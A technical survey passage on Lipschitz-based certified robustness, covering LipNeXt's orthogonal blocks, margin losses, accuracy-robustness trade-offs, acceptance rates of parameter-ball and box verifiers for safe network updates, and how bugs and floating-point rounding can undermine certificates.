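Brau and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Anil and colleagues that ordinary stacks of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent |x| at full slope. But ReLU works well in residual layers, which add a computed change to their input. For example, the layer x − 2 × ReLU(x) equals −|x| and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant over a bounded region. The loss of margin therefore comes from combining ReLU with plain layers, and a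 developer can fix it by changing either the activation or the layer type.

### One LipNeXt block in full

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, uses orthogonal matrices throughout. Its largest version has 32 identical blocks. Between blocks, the image is a grid with a list of numbers, the channels, at each position. Each block performs five steps:

1. Add a learned number to all the channels at each position, which helps the network distinguish positions.
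2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move one sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and the same share to the right, up and down. Numbers that leave the grid re-enter on the opposite side. The other three quarters of the channels stay in place.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix, M, and add a learned constant to each channel.
5. Replace three quarters of the channels with their absolute values and leave the rest unchanged.

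In symbols, the block computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

where X is the input, p and b are the added numbers, S is the shift and σ is the last step.

The first four steps preserve the distance between any two inputs. Adding the same numbers to both inputs does not change their difference, orthogonal matrices preserve its length, and the shift only rearranges its entries. The last step cannot increase the distance, because |a| and |b| never differ by more than a and b do. Each block therefore has a constant of at most 1, and so does a stack of 32. After the last block, the network computes the length of each channel across all positions, a step that has a constant of 1.

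The shift replaces convolution. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image or flip its sign. Without the shift, the network cannot combine information from different positions. In a test on CIFAR-10, removing it lowered clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) from 85.0% to 62.2%.

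The sample code printed in the paper uses the height of the grid, instead of the number of channels, to calculate how many channels get absolute values. The block still has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it can be far less non-linear than the text describes, so developers should check the code before copying it.

During training, the optimiser multiplies R and M by orthogonal matrices very close to the identity, so the results stay orthogonal. Each of these small rotations is the exponential of a matrix Δ that equals minus its transpose. For the smallest updates, the optimiser saves time by approximating the exponential as I + Δ + Δ²/2. This approximation can lengthen a vector by up to about two parts in ten million per step, and the errors accumulate, so the method resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

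The two matrices in each block contain almost all of the model's parameters. With 5,792 channels, each matrix has 33.5 million entries, so 32 blocks have about 2.1 billion in total.

### Losses that reward margin

A network with L = 1 can still have tiny margins. Their size depends on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For two classes, the standard cross-entropy loss on one image is ln(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the true class's lead. Multiplying the scores by s changes the loss to ln(1 + e^(−sg)) and has the same effect as raising L from 1 to s.

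An image with a lead of 0.2 can just be certified at radius 36/255. With s = 1, its loss is 0.60, only slightly below the 0.69 for a tie, so training continues to widen the lead, even when this makes results on harder images worse. With s = 32, the loss is only 0.0017, so training concentrates on images that the network still gets wrong. Raising s therefore shifts the emphasis from wide margins on easy images to clean accuracy.

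Chiron and colleagues measured the effect by training networks on CIFAR-10 with different fixed values of L. The last two rows of the table show *LiST*, their method for adjusting L during training.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% |
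| *LiST*, no offset | 86.6% | 34.5% |
| *LiST*, offset of 3 | 76.9% | 63.1% |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improved both clean and certified accuracy, so L = 1 is a poor setting with an unmodified loss. Beyond 4, clean accuracy rose slowly while certified accuracy fell sharply. This fall overstates how much stability the network lost. At L = 128, the verifier could certify only 0.8% of images, but the network still classified 32.8% correctly under attack at a radius of 0.5, more than three times the certification radius.

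*LiST* chooses L by calibration, or matching the network's confidence to its accuracy. After each pass through the data, it finds the temperature T that best calibrates the network on held-out images, then divides L by T. If the network is overconfident, T is above 1 and L falls. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10.

A calibrated network is not necessarily good for certification. Without an offset, *LiST* certified just over half as many images as the network with L = 4. In a separate test, its certified accuracy fell from 37.6% with 10,000 training images to 25.8% with 50,000, because L rose from 15.7 to 34.7. The table reports 34.5% for the same full-data setting, and the paper does not explain the difference. A developer who wants more acceptances should therefore add an offset.

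Training can subtract an offset from the true class's score, which has the same effect as the allowance that Tsuzuku and colleagues added to every rival score. With an offset of 3, *LiST* certified 63.1% of images, but clean accuracy fell by almost 10 points. Other losses adjust to each image. LipNeXt uses EMMA, a loss that adapts the offset to the strongest rival class on each image. BRONet's loss gives less weight to images that already have a comfortable margin, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

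### Certified accuracy of the best networks

The table gives the best LipNeXt results on four standard test sets. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and Tiny-ImageNet has 200. All radii are l2 distances.

| Test set and network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 512 million parameters, extra images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100, 512 million parameters, extra images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
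| Tiny-ImageNet, 256 million parameters | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion parameters, trained for 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion parameters, trained for 1 | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

LipNeXt still appears to be the leading design of this kind. The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues describes no newer one, and *LiST* used a much smaller network whose certified accuracy is well below LipNeXt's.

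Networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds do less well under the l-infinity norm. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports 79.2% clean and 65.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255 with a training method called AD-CERT. It lists 67.7% and 56.9% for SortNet, a network with a built-in bound for that norm.

On ImageNet at radius 1, LipNeXt certified 8.2 percentage points more images than LiResNet, which certified 14.2%. LiResNet has only 51 million parameters, so LipNeXt's larger size may explain part of the gain. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt beat BRONet by 3.6 points when neither trained on extra images. With generated images added to its training data, BRONet reached 40.7%, only 0.5 points below LipNeXt.

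Each of the first three rows gives results for one network at several radii, so it can be read as a coverage curve. True coverage is somewhat higher, because the verifier also accepts some wrong predictions. On CIFAR-10, the figure falls by 11.0 points over the first 36/255 of radius, 13.1 over the second and 12.8 over the third. At 108/255, the verifier rejects about 40% of the correct predictions. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figure falls by fewer points per step, but accuracy is lower to begin with, and the verifier rejects 60% of the correct predictions at the same radius.

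The two ImageNet rows do not form a curve because they describe different networks. Training for radius 1 reduced clean accuracy by 16 points before the verifier rejected any inputs. The same radius also allows a smaller change per colour value on larger images. If spread evenly over all the colour values, a change of 36/255 is about 0.65 of a level on a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.09 on an ImageNet photograph of the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

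Coverage curves can cross, so the best network depends on the radius. Without extra training images, a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters had 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified 43.3% at radius 108/255. An older network built from AOL layers had 71.6% clean accuracy but certified 49.0% at the same radius. A developer should therefore choose the radius ε before choosing a network or a loss.

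### Is the trade-off inherent?

Researchers disagree about whether accuracy and robustness must conflict or whether current training methods cause the conflict. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs data for which the conflict is unavoidable. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the many other features is almost useless on its own, because it is normally distributed with a mean only very slightly shifted towards the correct class.

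The average of 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a lean of 0.03 toward the correct class, identifies the class more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features lean toward the wrong class. The strong feature still points to the same class, because a change of 0.06 is far too small to turn +1 into −1.

Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy is then right at most 19% of the time under attack. In class +1, 5% of cases have a strong feature of −1 and weak features that lean towards +1. A classifier with a 1% error rate can answer "−1" on at most a fifth of these. After the attack, 95% of the cases in class −1 look exactly like them, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of those right, which is 19% of the class. The few remaining cases do not raise this limit. A classifier that uses only the strong feature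 is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images of different classes are well separated. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart in l-infinity distance, almost seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. Three other image collections gave similar results, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

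If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the nearest class is perfectly accurate and stable at every radius below r. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other, so after a move shorter than r, it is less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest. The distance to each class is a Lipschitz function with a constant of 1, so a suitable ball verifier could certify these predictions.

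The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but building it requires knowing every possible image in each class. The measurements cover only the images in the collections, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not establish perfect accuracy on new ones. The measurements also do not show whether such a classifier exists for the l2 radii in the table above. Images with an l-infinity distance of 0.212 are guaranteed to be at least 0.212 apart in l2, which is enough for a radius of half that, 0.106, but not for 36/255, or about 0.141. The actual l2 distances are probably much larger, since different photographs usually differ in many pixels.

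The two results are compatible. In the constructed data, the weak features have normal distributions that overlap everywhere, so the classes are not separated. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfect classifier may exist for a real image collection, but argue that training could still favour fragile features. The practical question is therefore whether training can find a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

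Béthune and colleagues show that a Lipschitz constant of 1 is not what prevents this. They trained a network with that constant to fit random labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy, so such a network can learn extremely complicated boundaries. The experiment does not show how large the margins are, and a complicated boundary may pass very close to the images. They accept that there is a trade-off and argue that the loss determines where a network falls on it. At one extreme, a loss that rewards only the average margin can produce a classifier that is wrong almost half the time, even when the classes do not overlap. *LiST*'s results are consistent with this, since changing L or the offset moved the same design between high clean accuracy and high certified accuracy.

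Much of the trade-off seems to come from a shortage of training data. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images, and under attack it classified 93% of the training images correctly but only 44% of the test images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images. More recently, Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training data of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, which raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.2 points and its certified accuracy at 108/255 by 11.6 points. The two could not have improved together if the network had already reached an inherent limit.

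Extra data may still not close the gap with ordinary networks, because they benefit from it too. Tsipras and colleagues found that training on attacked images improved clean accuracy when data were scarce but reduced it with the full training set. More data also brings diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified robust accuracy. At that rate, a gain of about 20% would take 16 times as many images.

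## Predicting and raising the share of updates accepted

A parameter ball's acceptance rate depends on the proposed updates as much as on the ball. The ball around Scrivens's robot controller accepts every update at one scale and almost none at a scale 30 times larger. A short calculation predicts both results.

### The chi-square calculation

Suppose a random update changes each of d parameters independently, by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The verifier accepts the update if its length is below r, or equivalently if its squared length divided by σ² is below r²/σ². That quotient is a sum of d squared standard normal variables, so it follows what statisticians call the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, χ²_d. This gives the formula in Scrivens's theory paper:

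P(accept) = P(χ²_d < r²/σ²).

For two parameters, the probability is simply 1 − e^(−r²/(2σ²)), or 39% when σ equals r. For larger d, standard statistical software computes it.

With many parameters, the probability falls from near 1 to near 0 as σ increases through a narrow range. Each of the d terms has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so their sum has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). The standard deviation is √(2/d) of the mean, a fraction that shrinks as d grows, so almost all updates have a length close to σ√d. The verifier therefore accepts nearly all updates when σ is clearly below r/√d, just over half when σ equals r/√d, and almost none when σ is clearly above it.

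Lowering acceptance from 99% to 1% takes a 21-fold increase in σ with two parameters, a 24% increase with 240, and a 2.5% increase with 17,408. The table applies the formula to the 240-parameter controller with r = 0.00731.

| Update scale (σ) | Typical length | r²/σ² | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00033 | 0.0051 | 491 | 1, to within 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.00047 | 0.0073 | 242 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 0.155 | 0.53 | 2 × 10⁻²⁶⁸ |

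The first row agrees with the run in which the verifier accepted all 500 updates. The last row uses the scale at which Scrivens tested the rival gates, and its prediction explains why the ball accepted nothing there. Two other experiments tested the switch by setting σ to r/√d. The verifier accepted 107 of 200 updates to a simulated arm (MuJoCo's Reacher, with 496 parameters) and 105 of 200 to a simulated swimmer with 1,408 parameters. The formula predicts about 101 for each, and the differences are well within chance variation.

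The probability is positive in all three rows. A verifier that checked updates at σ = 0.01 forever would therefore satisfy the requirement of unbounded utility, because a positive constant added infinitely many times has an infinite sum. But it would have to check about 5 × 10²⁶⁷ updates, on average, to accept one, which would take far longer than the age of the universe at 0.01 milliseconds per check. A proof that the true-positive rate is above zero is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is useful.

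### From acceptance to the true-positive rate

If L is valid, every accepted update is safe, so

TPR = P(accept) / P(safe).

The theory paper calls the acceptance probability the TPR, which is correct only if every proposed update is safe. Since P(safe) is at most 1, the acceptance probability is a lower bound on the TPR.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of safe updates that the verifier accepts. At σ = 0.01, about 19% of updates are safe, and the TPR is about 10⁻²⁶⁷. At σ = 0.00047, 55% of updates lie inside the ball, but Scrivens does not report the share that is safe. If it were 80%, the TPR would be 55/80, or 69%. At σ = 0.00033, practically every update lies inside the ball, so the TPR is about 100%.

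The problem at σ = 0.01 also appears with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose controller has 1,824 parameters. At σ = 0.079, 61% of random updates were safe, but a typical update had length 3.4, while the certified radius was 0.375. The formula gives an acceptance probability below 10⁻¹³⁰⁰. If L is valid, the ball is sound in such cases, but it contains almost none of the safe updates.

A better estimate of L would not raise the acceptance rate enough. Even the lowest value consistent with the sampled slopes would give the 240-parameter controller a radius of only 0.0183, and the acceptance probability at σ = 0.01 would still be about 10⁻¹⁷³. To accept half the updates at that σ, the ball would need a radius of 0.155. A developer who wants to accept a useful share of updates has to change the updates, the shape of the region or its centre.

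### Larger networks need smaller updates

Scrivens built balls for seven controllers with 84 to 17,408 parameters and calculated σ* = r/√d, the update scale at which each ball accepts about half of the updates. These values come from sampled Lipschitz constants. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with the analytical constants from the same experiment.

| Parameters (d) | Margin | Radius, sampled L | σ*, sampled L | Radius, analytical L | σ*, analytical L |
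|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.481 | 0.0629 | 0.00686 | 0.0090 | 0.00098 |
| 240 | 0.292 | 0.0262 | 0.00169 | 0.0021 | 0.00013 |
| 768 | 0.477 | 0.0511 | 0.00185 | 0.00085 | 0.000031 |
| 2,688 | 0.316 | 0.0346 | 0.00067 | 0.00017 | 0.0000033 |
| 5,760 | 0.381 | 0.0529 | 0.00070 | 0.00017 | 0.0000023 |
| 9,984 | 0.340 | 0.0562 | 0.00056 | 0.00008 | 0.0000008 |
| 17,408 | 0.203 | 0.0238 | 0.00018 | 0.00003 | 0.0000002 |

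Scrivens derives the law σ* ∝ d^−0.54 from the fourth column. The formula gives an exponent of −0.5 when the radius is constant, and the sampled radii show no clear trend. The law therefore mostly reflects geometry, because spreading the same total length over more parameters leaves less for each one.

The analytical radii, by contrast, shrink by a factor of about 290 between the first row and the last, and σ* falls roughly as d^−1.6 (a fit to all seven rows gives −1.5). With 207 times as many parameters, the largest controller has a usable update scale about 4,200 times smaller, at 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers between 1 and 2 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a typical change to a weight in that range would be only two rounding steps.

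The true constants are unknown, so the true exponent could lie anywhere between the two. Under the first law, a well-aimed update can be about as long in a large network as in a small one. Under the second, the ball becomes too small for useful changes in any direction as the network grows.

### Aiming the updates

The guarantee covers any update short enough to stay inside the ball, whatever its direction and however it was chosen. A developer can therefore replace random updates with steps along the gradient of performance, the direction in which performance rises fastest.

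Suppose performance has a gradient of size G with respect to d parameters. A short step of length ℓ along the gradient raises performance by about G × ℓ. A random step of the same length typically changes it by about G × ℓ/√d, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. With 240 parameters, a step along the gradient gains about 15 times as much as a typical random step that raises performance.

In the earlier experiment, where 200 steps inside one ball raised performance by about 3%, Scrivens estimated the gradient by changing the parameters by 0.0001 in ten directions and measuring performance each time. If those directions were random, the estimated gradient would capture only about a fifth (√(10/240)) of the true slope. Each step would still gain about three times as much as a typical random step that happens to improve performance.

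Generating these updates took ten performance measurements per step, or about 2,000 over the 200 steps. If each measurement takes as much simulation as an oracle check, running the oracle on all 200 proposals would have added only 10% to the total simulation. The ball saves much more when gradients come from ordinary backpropagation, which needs no extra simulation, or when the oracle is far slower than the performance measurement.

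Aimed updates also depend more on a valid L. Parameters that strongly affect performance may also strongly affect the robot's path, so the search can move in sensitive directions that random sampling missed.

### Separate radii for groups of parameters

A single L has to cover the most sensitive direction, even if an update does not move in that direction. Scrivens therefore computed separate constants for groups of parameters, such as one layer's weights or biases. If an update changes only one group, its length has to be less than m divided by that group's constant.

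The largest gain came from the time constants of the recurrent controller, which set how quickly each internal unit's state decays. These 12 of the 240 parameters had a radius of 0.987, about 37 times the radius for the whole network. In a larger recurrent controller, the radius for the time constants was 9 times that for the whole network. In two feedforward controllers, the best group was the first layer's biases, with radii 3.4 and 4.3 times those for the whole network.

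The effect on acceptance is even greater under the chi-square formula, because the update is also spread over fewer parameters. For the whole network, the reported figures imply that the verifier switches from accepting most updates to rejecting most at σ ≈ 0.0017. For the time constants alone, it switches at σ = 0.987/√12 ≈ 0.28, about 165 times higher. At σ = 0.01, the verifier would accept nearly every update that changed only the time constants.

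When several groups change together, the verifier can add up their possible effects. If group k moves a distance d_k and has a constant L_k, the update is safe when

sum of L_k × d_k < m,

provided that each L_k holds wherever the other groups may move. For the 240-parameter controller, the margin implied by the reported radii is about 0.38 and the constant for the time constants about 0.39. Moving the time constants by 0.5 could therefore use up about 0.19 of the margin, which leaves the other half for the rest of the network.

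When all groups change, this sum can be more cautious than a single ball because it assumes that every group pushes the robot in the worst direction at once. Combining the group constants into one bound for the whole network gives 33.7, whereas Scrivens reports a whole-network constant of 14.4. If all the constants are valid, a developer can run both tests and accept an update that passes either. The group constants are probably sampled, since the whole-network figure is close to the other sampled constants and far below the analytical ones.

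The time constants have a large group radius because the robot's path responds weakly to them, so a large radius does not mean that the network can change its behaviour much. Every accepted controller still keeps each path within m of the original. Group radii help most when a small adjustment to the path is enough, or when the developer has a separate reason to update only certain parameters.

The theory paper lists as an open problem whether a better-shaped region, such as an ellipsoid, could be checked as quickly as a ball. The group test partly answers this, because it allows more movement in less sensitive groups and needs only one pass over the parameters. Finding valid constants for the groups is the harder part.

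### Moving the centre

Ball chaining removes the limit on distance from the first network. Scrivens's version repeats four steps:

1. Measure the margin of the current centre, estimate L there and compute the radius.
2. Take a fixed number of gradient steps, accepting only networks inside the ball.
3. Choose the accepted network with the best performance.
4. Run the oracle on it and, if it passes with a positive margin, make it the next centre.

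On steering around obstacles, ten balls with 50 steps each raised performance by an average of 10.4% over five runs, compared with 2.95% in the single-ball experiment. On Reacher, ten balls with 40 steps each raised the average reward by 4.31. The controllers finished an average of 3.5 times the first ball's radius from the start on the obstacle task, and 17.2 times on Reacher. The table shows one run for each task.

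| Ball | Obstacle task: score | Margin | Radius | Reacher: reward | Margin | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1965 | 0.357 | 0.0499 | −11.9 | 2.88 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 0.2050 | 0.186 | 0.0222 | −9.9 | 3.69 | 0.302 |
| 7 | 0.2094 | 0.102 | 0.0067 | −9.3 | 4.31 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.2131 | 0.050 | 0.0070 | −8.7 | 5.61 | 0.780 |

On the obstacle task, the margin fell by 86%. The better controllers passed closer to the obstacles, which left less room for the next ball. The score also improved more slowly, rising by 0.0114 between the first and fifth balls but by only 0.0052 between the fifth and tenth.

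This run suggests a limit to how far chaining can move through parameter space, although Scrivens describes the movement it allows as unbounded. The margin shrank by about 20% per ball on average. If that continued and L stayed at its final value, the radii of all later balls would add up to only about 0.03, however many there were. Scrivens acknowledges that the margin can converge to zero when the search pushes towards a safety boundary.

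On Reacher, the margin nearly doubled and the radius grew tenfold. Safety is defined here by a reward limit of −20, so training for a higher reward also moves the controller away from that limit. This largely explains why improvement made the system safer, which Scrivens calls remarkable. (The reported margins are smaller than the gap between the average reward and −20, perhaps because they use the worst trial.) The two tasks therefore differ in whether improving performance also improves safety. Scrivens also chained balls on a language model and on an arm with added obstacles, where one run in five produced false acceptances.

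#### What chaining costs

The oracle has to check the first centre and each of the ten new ones, so the obstacle task needed at least 11 oracle runs. Checking every proposal directly would have taken 500. But gradients and Lipschitz constants probably required far more simulation. The estimates below assume that chaining used ten measurements per gradient and 220 to 300 samples per Lipschitz constant, as in Scrivens's other experiments on this task.

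| Purpose | Chaining | Oracle on every proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating gradients | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Comparing the performance of proposals | 500 | 500 |
| Checking safety | 11 | 500 |
| Estimating Lipschitz constants | 2,200–3,000 | 0 |
| Total simulation runs | about 7,700–8,500 | 6,000 |

On these assumptions, chaining needed roughly 30–40% more simulation than checking every proposal with the oracle. It avoided 489 safety checks but took at least 2,200 runs to estimate Lipschitz constants, because each ball was used for only 50 steps. An analytical constant would avoid the sampling but make each radius about 13 times smaller for a controller of this size.

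Each new centre adds another constant that could be wrong. If each of ten estimates independently had a 99% chance of being valid, the chance that all ten were valid would be about 90%. The reported radii suggest that the estimates are unstable. On the obstacle task, the constant implied by the margin and radius was about 6 for the fifth ball and 22 for the sixth, although the sixth ball's centre lay inside the fifth ball. The ratio between these constants is larger than the safety factor of 2.5, so that factor may not cover the variation between nearby points. This does not prove that the fifth ball contained an unsafe controller.

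### Searching for the largest certified box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search directly for what they call a locally invariant domain, a connected region around the current parameters in which every network meets a stated requirement. In their experiments, the requirement is a minimum accuracy on a task the network has already learned. Their method uses neither a margin nor a Lipschitz constant.

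The search uses simple shapes because finding the largest region of arbitrary shape is intractable. The main shape is a box, which gives each parameter its own lower and upper limit. The framework also allows zonotopes, whose slanted sides can represent links between parameters. For example, a zonotope could allow two weights to rise together but not separately.

To certify a box, the method uses interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of numbers through the network. If an input is 3 and its weight lies between 1.9 and 2.1, the product lies between 5.7 and 6.3. The method does the same at every layer, then assumes the worst case for each example, in which the correct class gets its lowest possible score and every other class gets its highest. If the correct class still scores highest on enough examples, every network in the box meets the requirement on those examples.

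The ranges can be much too wide. If a later layer subtracts the product from itself, the result is always 0, but the interval calculation gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6 because it treats the two copies as independent. These errors accumulate with depth, so the certified box may be far smaller than the true safe region.

The search widens the box by gradient ascent, with a penalty for violating the requirement. The penalty's weight rises when the certified worst case is too poor and falls when there is room to spare. Because accuracy changes in jumps, the search uses a smooth substitute based on the probability given to the correct class. A final check certifies the box using actual accuracy.

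Once the box is ready, any training method can propose updates. An update that would fall outside the box is moved back inside, so the acceptance rate is no longer informative. A developer has to measure how much of the intended improvement survives instead.

#### Boxes compared with balls

A box has an advantage when some parameters matter much more than others. Suppose the margin falls linearly as the parameters change, and all 240 parameters matter equally. A box that treats them equally can extend only r/√240 either side of the centre in each parameter. As an accept-or-reject test, it would accept half of random updates at about a third of the update scale at which the ball accepts half. If only 12 parameters matter, the box can leave the other 228 unrestricted, and this scale rises to about 2.3 times the ball's. These figures assume perfect bounds for both shapes. Neither Scrivens nor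 Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compare a ball with a box on the same network.

#### What the guarantee means

The guarantee is certain for the examples used in the final check. For new examples it is probabilistic and concerns average accuracy, so an updated network may still fail on individual examples that the old one got right.

With 10,000 independent examples held out from the search, the statistical correction is 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. To guarantee 90% accuracy on new data, the certified worst-case accuracy on those examples must therefore be at least 91.2%. One correction covers every network in a fixed box, because the interval calculation gives each example a single worst-case result for the whole box. For ten boxes whose guarantees must all hold together, the correction rises to 1.6 points.

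#### Results

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on networks that learn a series of tasks. In one test, a network learned handwritten digits two at a time and had to distinguish all the digits seen so far. Its accuracy on the second pair was 20% when the search maximised only the size of the box. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used sample data from the second task to choose which parameters could move and froze the other 82.5% of parameters. Without such data, the best result was 39%. Results varied between runs, with standard deviations of 15–18 percentage points for the 73% figure and about 25 for the 39% figure.

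Freezing most of the parameters removes most of the box's dimensions, yet it nearly quadrupled accuracy on the new task. The method requires the developer to know roughly what the next task will be.

For larger models, the researchers certified only the last part of the network. On CIFAR-10, they updated only the final classifier of an image network. In tests on hate speech and on the sentiment of texts in several languages, they trained a linear layer on the fixed outputs of existing language models. These updates kept non-trivial guarantees on the first task, though accuracy on the new task was sometimes slightly lower. The tests do not show that the method can certify updates throughout a language model. Because the bounds loosen with depth, the search tends to give early layers very narrow ranges, which can leave them practically frozen in a deep network.

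The extra computation was moderate. Learning two digit tasks took 43.2 seconds, including 12.9 seconds to find the box, while ordinary training took 16.1 seconds.

Anisimov and colleagues, who need no statistical correction in their grid worlds, require the network to give the safe moves at each listed position a large enough share of its total probability. If two of three moves are safe, they must together receive more than two thirds. At least one safe move then has more than a third, and the unsafe move has less, so the network's preferred move is safe. The rule rejects some safe networks. If the safe moves have probabilities of 45% and 15% and the unsafe one has 40%, the preferred move is safe, but the safe moves total only 60%.

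In a second grid world, where an agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, the method earned as much reward on the new task as unrestricted training did. It kept the agent's preferred move safe at every listed position of the old task, while unrestricted training did so at 93% of them on average. On frozen lakes of up to 8 by 8 squares, the method kept perfect safety on the first lake, with a modest drop in performance on the second at the largest size.

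#### Recomputing the box

Boxes can also leave too little room for further updates. With several tasks, an updated network has to stay in the region where all their boxes overlap, and each new task can shrink this region. If the developer has kept examples from earlier tasks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a new box around the latest parameters whenever accuracy on the new task is too low. This works like ball chaining, but with stored examples instead of the safety oracle.

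In the digit experiments, it greatly improved performance in the harder settings. With 15,000 stored examples, the method outperformed A-GEM, which also stores old examples but gives no guarantee, when the network had to tell apart all the digits seen so far. But each new box was certified on only 200 examples per earlier task, which makes the correction for new data 8.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. A developer who wants a tight guarantee after each move has to certify the new box on many more examples.

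## Checking whether the zero is real

A ball verifier's false acceptance rate of zero is the conclusion of a proof, so it holds only if the proof's premises do. Anyone judging such a claim can ask five questions, in this order:

1. Is the Lipschitz constant L a proved upper bound or an estimate?
2. Does the computer's arithmetic respect the proof?
3. Does the safety oracle measure what matters?
4. Did the network at the centre of the ball pass the oracle?
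5. How much do tests on sampled cases show?

The verifier can accept bad cases if L is too small, a ball's centre is unsafe, or there is a rounding error. If the oracle is poor, the zero is still true but means little. Sampling can reveal false acceptances, but finding none doesn't prove that there are none.

### Is L proved?

A proved L has a derivation that covers every point in the ball. The derivation should state which output L bounds, in which norm and over what region, and the margin must use the same output and units. If any of this is missing, the claim of zero false acceptances is only conditional.

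By this standard, all of Scrivens's zeros are conditional, even those labelled unconditional, because the constants they rely on describe the slope only at the centre of the ball. Scrivens argues that better estimation steadily strengthens a conditional zero, but more sampling only raises the largest slope found so far and does not show how much higher the true maximum is.

### Does the arithmetic respect the proof?

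Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in the common 32-bit format) and rounds off the rest. This rounding can invalidate a certificate because the verifier may compute L or the radius slightly wrong, or because the network may produce scores that differ from those in the proof.

The verifier's own code is the easier part to fix. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the published software for the method of Leino and colleagues and found two programming errors and a rounding problem. One of the errors made L far too small for certain networks. On an ordinary digit classifier altered to trigger this error, the software reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius changed the prediction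 for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the software had certified all 8,682.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. The replacement calculates with exact fractions to avoid unintended rounding. Where it must approximate, as with square roots, they proved that the error cannot cause a false acceptance.

It also replaces power iteration, which approaches a layer's spectral norm from below, with Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Gram iteration starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose squares the spectral norm, so the square root of the product's Frobenius norm is also an upper bound, and usually a much closer one. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose spectral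 norm is 1.6180, the bound is 1.732 at the start, 1.627 after one round and 1.6181 after two.

On a CIFAR-10 network, the proved code certified 46.12% of test images, only 0.30 percentage points fewer than the unverified software. But arithmetic with exact fractions is slow, and computing L for that network took 19 hours.

#### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof still treats the network as if it calculated with real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this matters. On three ordinary image classifiers, a search found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, which are smaller than the radii people use.

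Murray then altered the networks' weights to magnify rounding errors, which lowered each network's accuracy by less than two points. The verifier could not detect the change because L and the margins stayed almost the same in real arithmetic. On the altered digit classifier, 24 of the 9,549 certified test images had a nearby image with a different prediction. On the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, 370 certified images (7.9%) did. These counts are minimums, since the search could have missed others. Rounding is therefore less of a concern for developers who trained the network themselves than for those who downloaded it from someone they don't know.

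Raising L does not solve the problem. Rounding can move a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a network running in floating point has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the real-number L and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Let E₁ be the most that rounding can change the margin at the original input, and E₂ the most it can change the margin anywhere in the ball. If L bounds the gap between the two scores directly, the verifier accepts when

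computed margin > L × ε + E₁ + E₂.

Both allowances are necessary because the Lipschitz bound applies only to real-number margins. The proof has to go from the computed margin to the real one at the original input, then from the real margin to the computed one at the altered input. With a margin of 1.4 and L × ε = 1.3, the real-number test accepts. If E₁ and E₂ are 0.06 each, the threshold rises to 1.42 and the corrected test abstains.

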